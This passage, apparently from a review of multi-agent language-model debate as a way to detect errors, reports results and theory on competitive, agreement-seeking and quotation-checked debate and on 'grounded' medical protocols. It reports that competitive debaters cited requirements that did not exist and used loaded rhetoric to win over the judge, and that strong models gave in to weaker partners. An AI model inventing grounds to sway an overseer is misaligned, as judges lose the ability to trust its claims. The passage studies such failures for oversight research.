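where the precision $P$ is the share of flagged responses that really contain a mistake and the recall $R$ is the share of mistaken responses that the system flags. The score puts more weight on recall. A system with 90% recall and 60% precision scores 82%, while one with the figures reversed scores 64%. It can also reward plain suspicion, because if half of the responses contain a mistake, a system that flags all of them scores 83%.

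In competitive debate, each model argued for an assigned verdict. On four of the six pairs, debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better of the two models working alone. In the three pairs that Chen and colleagues plot in detail, most of the loss came from recall. The debaters cited requirements that didn't exist and used phrases like "fundamentally flawed" to win over the judge. Agreement-seeking debate also scored below the better model on average, as strong models gave in to weaker partners.

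Each model was right on some questions the other got wrong, so a judge that always sided with whichever model was right would cut the better model's errors by 18% to 77%. As with oracle accuracy in general, part of that reduction would come from lucky guesses. Even if two models guessed independently on yes-or-no questions, such a judge would halve their errors.

### What debaters gain from telling the truth

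Chen and colleagues trace these failures to what each kind of debate rewards. Let $Y=1$ mean that the response contains a mistake and $Y=0$ that it doesn't. Before the debate, the judge's belief corresponds to the log-odds $\Lambda_0$, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. An ideal judge who reads the messages $m_A$ and $m_B$ moves to

$$\Lambda=\Lambda_0+\log\frac{p(m_A\mid Y=1)}{p(m_A\mid Y=0)}+\log\frac{p(m_B\mid Y=1)}{p(m_B\mid Y=0)},$$

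where every probability also depends on what the judge already knows.

Suppose the judge thinks a mistake is three times as likely as not. If debater A would accuse the response of a mistake just as confidently whether or not there was one, the accusation's term is $\log 1=0$ and the judge should ignore it. If debater B then produces a quotation that would turn up six times as often in a sound response as in a faulty one, the odds of a mistake fall from 3:1 to 1:2, which lowers the judge's belief in a mistake from 75% to 33%.

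Competitive debaters gain only when the judge takes their side. Chen and colleagues point out that such a game always has an outcome, known as a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information. The judge expects empty rhetoric and ignores it, so neither debater gains anything by being informative. In this worst case, an ideal judge makes exactly as many errors as it would without a debate. Better outcomes are also possible, so the argument is compatible with the results of Khan and colleagues and of Kenton and colleagues.

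It doesn't explain why competitive debate would do *worse* than no debate, since an ideal judge can always ignore what it reads. The losses of 14 to 45 points could happen only if at least some of the rhetoric swayed the judge. Access to information may be a simpler reason why the results differ. In the 2024 design, quotations gave the judge information it couldn't get otherwise. In the error-detection task, the judge was usually one of the debating models, so the messages gave it less new information.

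Debaters who seek agreement drop the points on which they disagree, so that information is lost. The loss can never help an ideal judge, and it does harm whenever the missing points would have changed the verdict.

In ColMAD, Chen and colleagues' collaborative protocol, debaters must support their claims with quotations, and a program checks that each quotation matches the original word for word. The debaters also look for weaknesses in their own claims, supply points that the other side missed and tell the judge how confident they are. ColMAD was the only protocol that beat the better single model on average over the six pairs, and its worst result was the least bad of the three protocols'. It also beat single models that took a vote using the same number of tokens. Since ColMAD combines the quotation check with several other changes, these comparisons don't show how much of the gain came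 from the check.

Chen and colleagues also prove that ColMAD's risk of error is no higher than that of agreement-seeking debate, which is no higher than that of competitive debate. The experiments are better evidence for ColMAD than this theorem, because the ranking depends heavily on the definitions. The proof evaluates competitive debate at its worst equilibrium and the other two at their best. It also assumes that collaborating debaters aim to be informative, but in practice they can only be instructed to do so.

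### Grounds that come from the models themselves

Some protocols require "grounded" claims but give the models no outside evidence to ground them in. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) describes one for medical questions. Each agent must write a claim, name a medical fact, mechanism or guideline that supports it, and say whether it agrees with a specific claim by another agent. An agent may change its answer only if it finds an error in its own reasoning or sees more convincing support for another answer. But all the support comes from the models' memory, so agents that share a misconception can all cite the same falsehood to defend it.

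Wang and Yang tested whether agents that agree on an answer also agree on the reasons. In their opening example, three agents correctly choose atropine for a slow heartbeat but give three incompatible explanations of how it works. To measure agreement, they split each explanation into steps and compared the steps across agents, with a penalty for contradictions. A score of 1 means complete agreement. After a round of ordinary debate among three copies of Qwen2.5-72B, the average score was 0.892 on one medical test and 0.881 on another. With the grounded protocol, the averages were 0.952 and 0.953.

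The score doesn't measure whether the reasoning is correct, so it can't show that the protocol protects a group from error. It may also be a poor measure of agreement, because agents that have to respond to one another's claims tend to repeat their wording, which makes their explanations look more alike. The required format raised the similarity of the texts before the agents had exchanged any messages. Ratings by medically trained readers correlated only weakly with the score (0.26).

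Real quotations are a better safeguard, but debaters can still misread them. Pavlíček and colleagues cite the developers of another fact-checking system, who note that a program can confirm that a quotation exists but not that it means what a debater says. In *Beyond Self-Critique*, Eze (2026) required debating agents to attach a word-for-word excerpt from a published abstract to every claim they called supported, and a separate classifier compared the claims with the excerpts. By Eze's measure, 21.7% of the claims were still hallucinated, compared with 25.9% when one model criticised its own work, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The excerpts also supported the claims no better in debate than in self-criticism, with classifier scores of 0.338 and 0.340 on a scale from 0 to 1.
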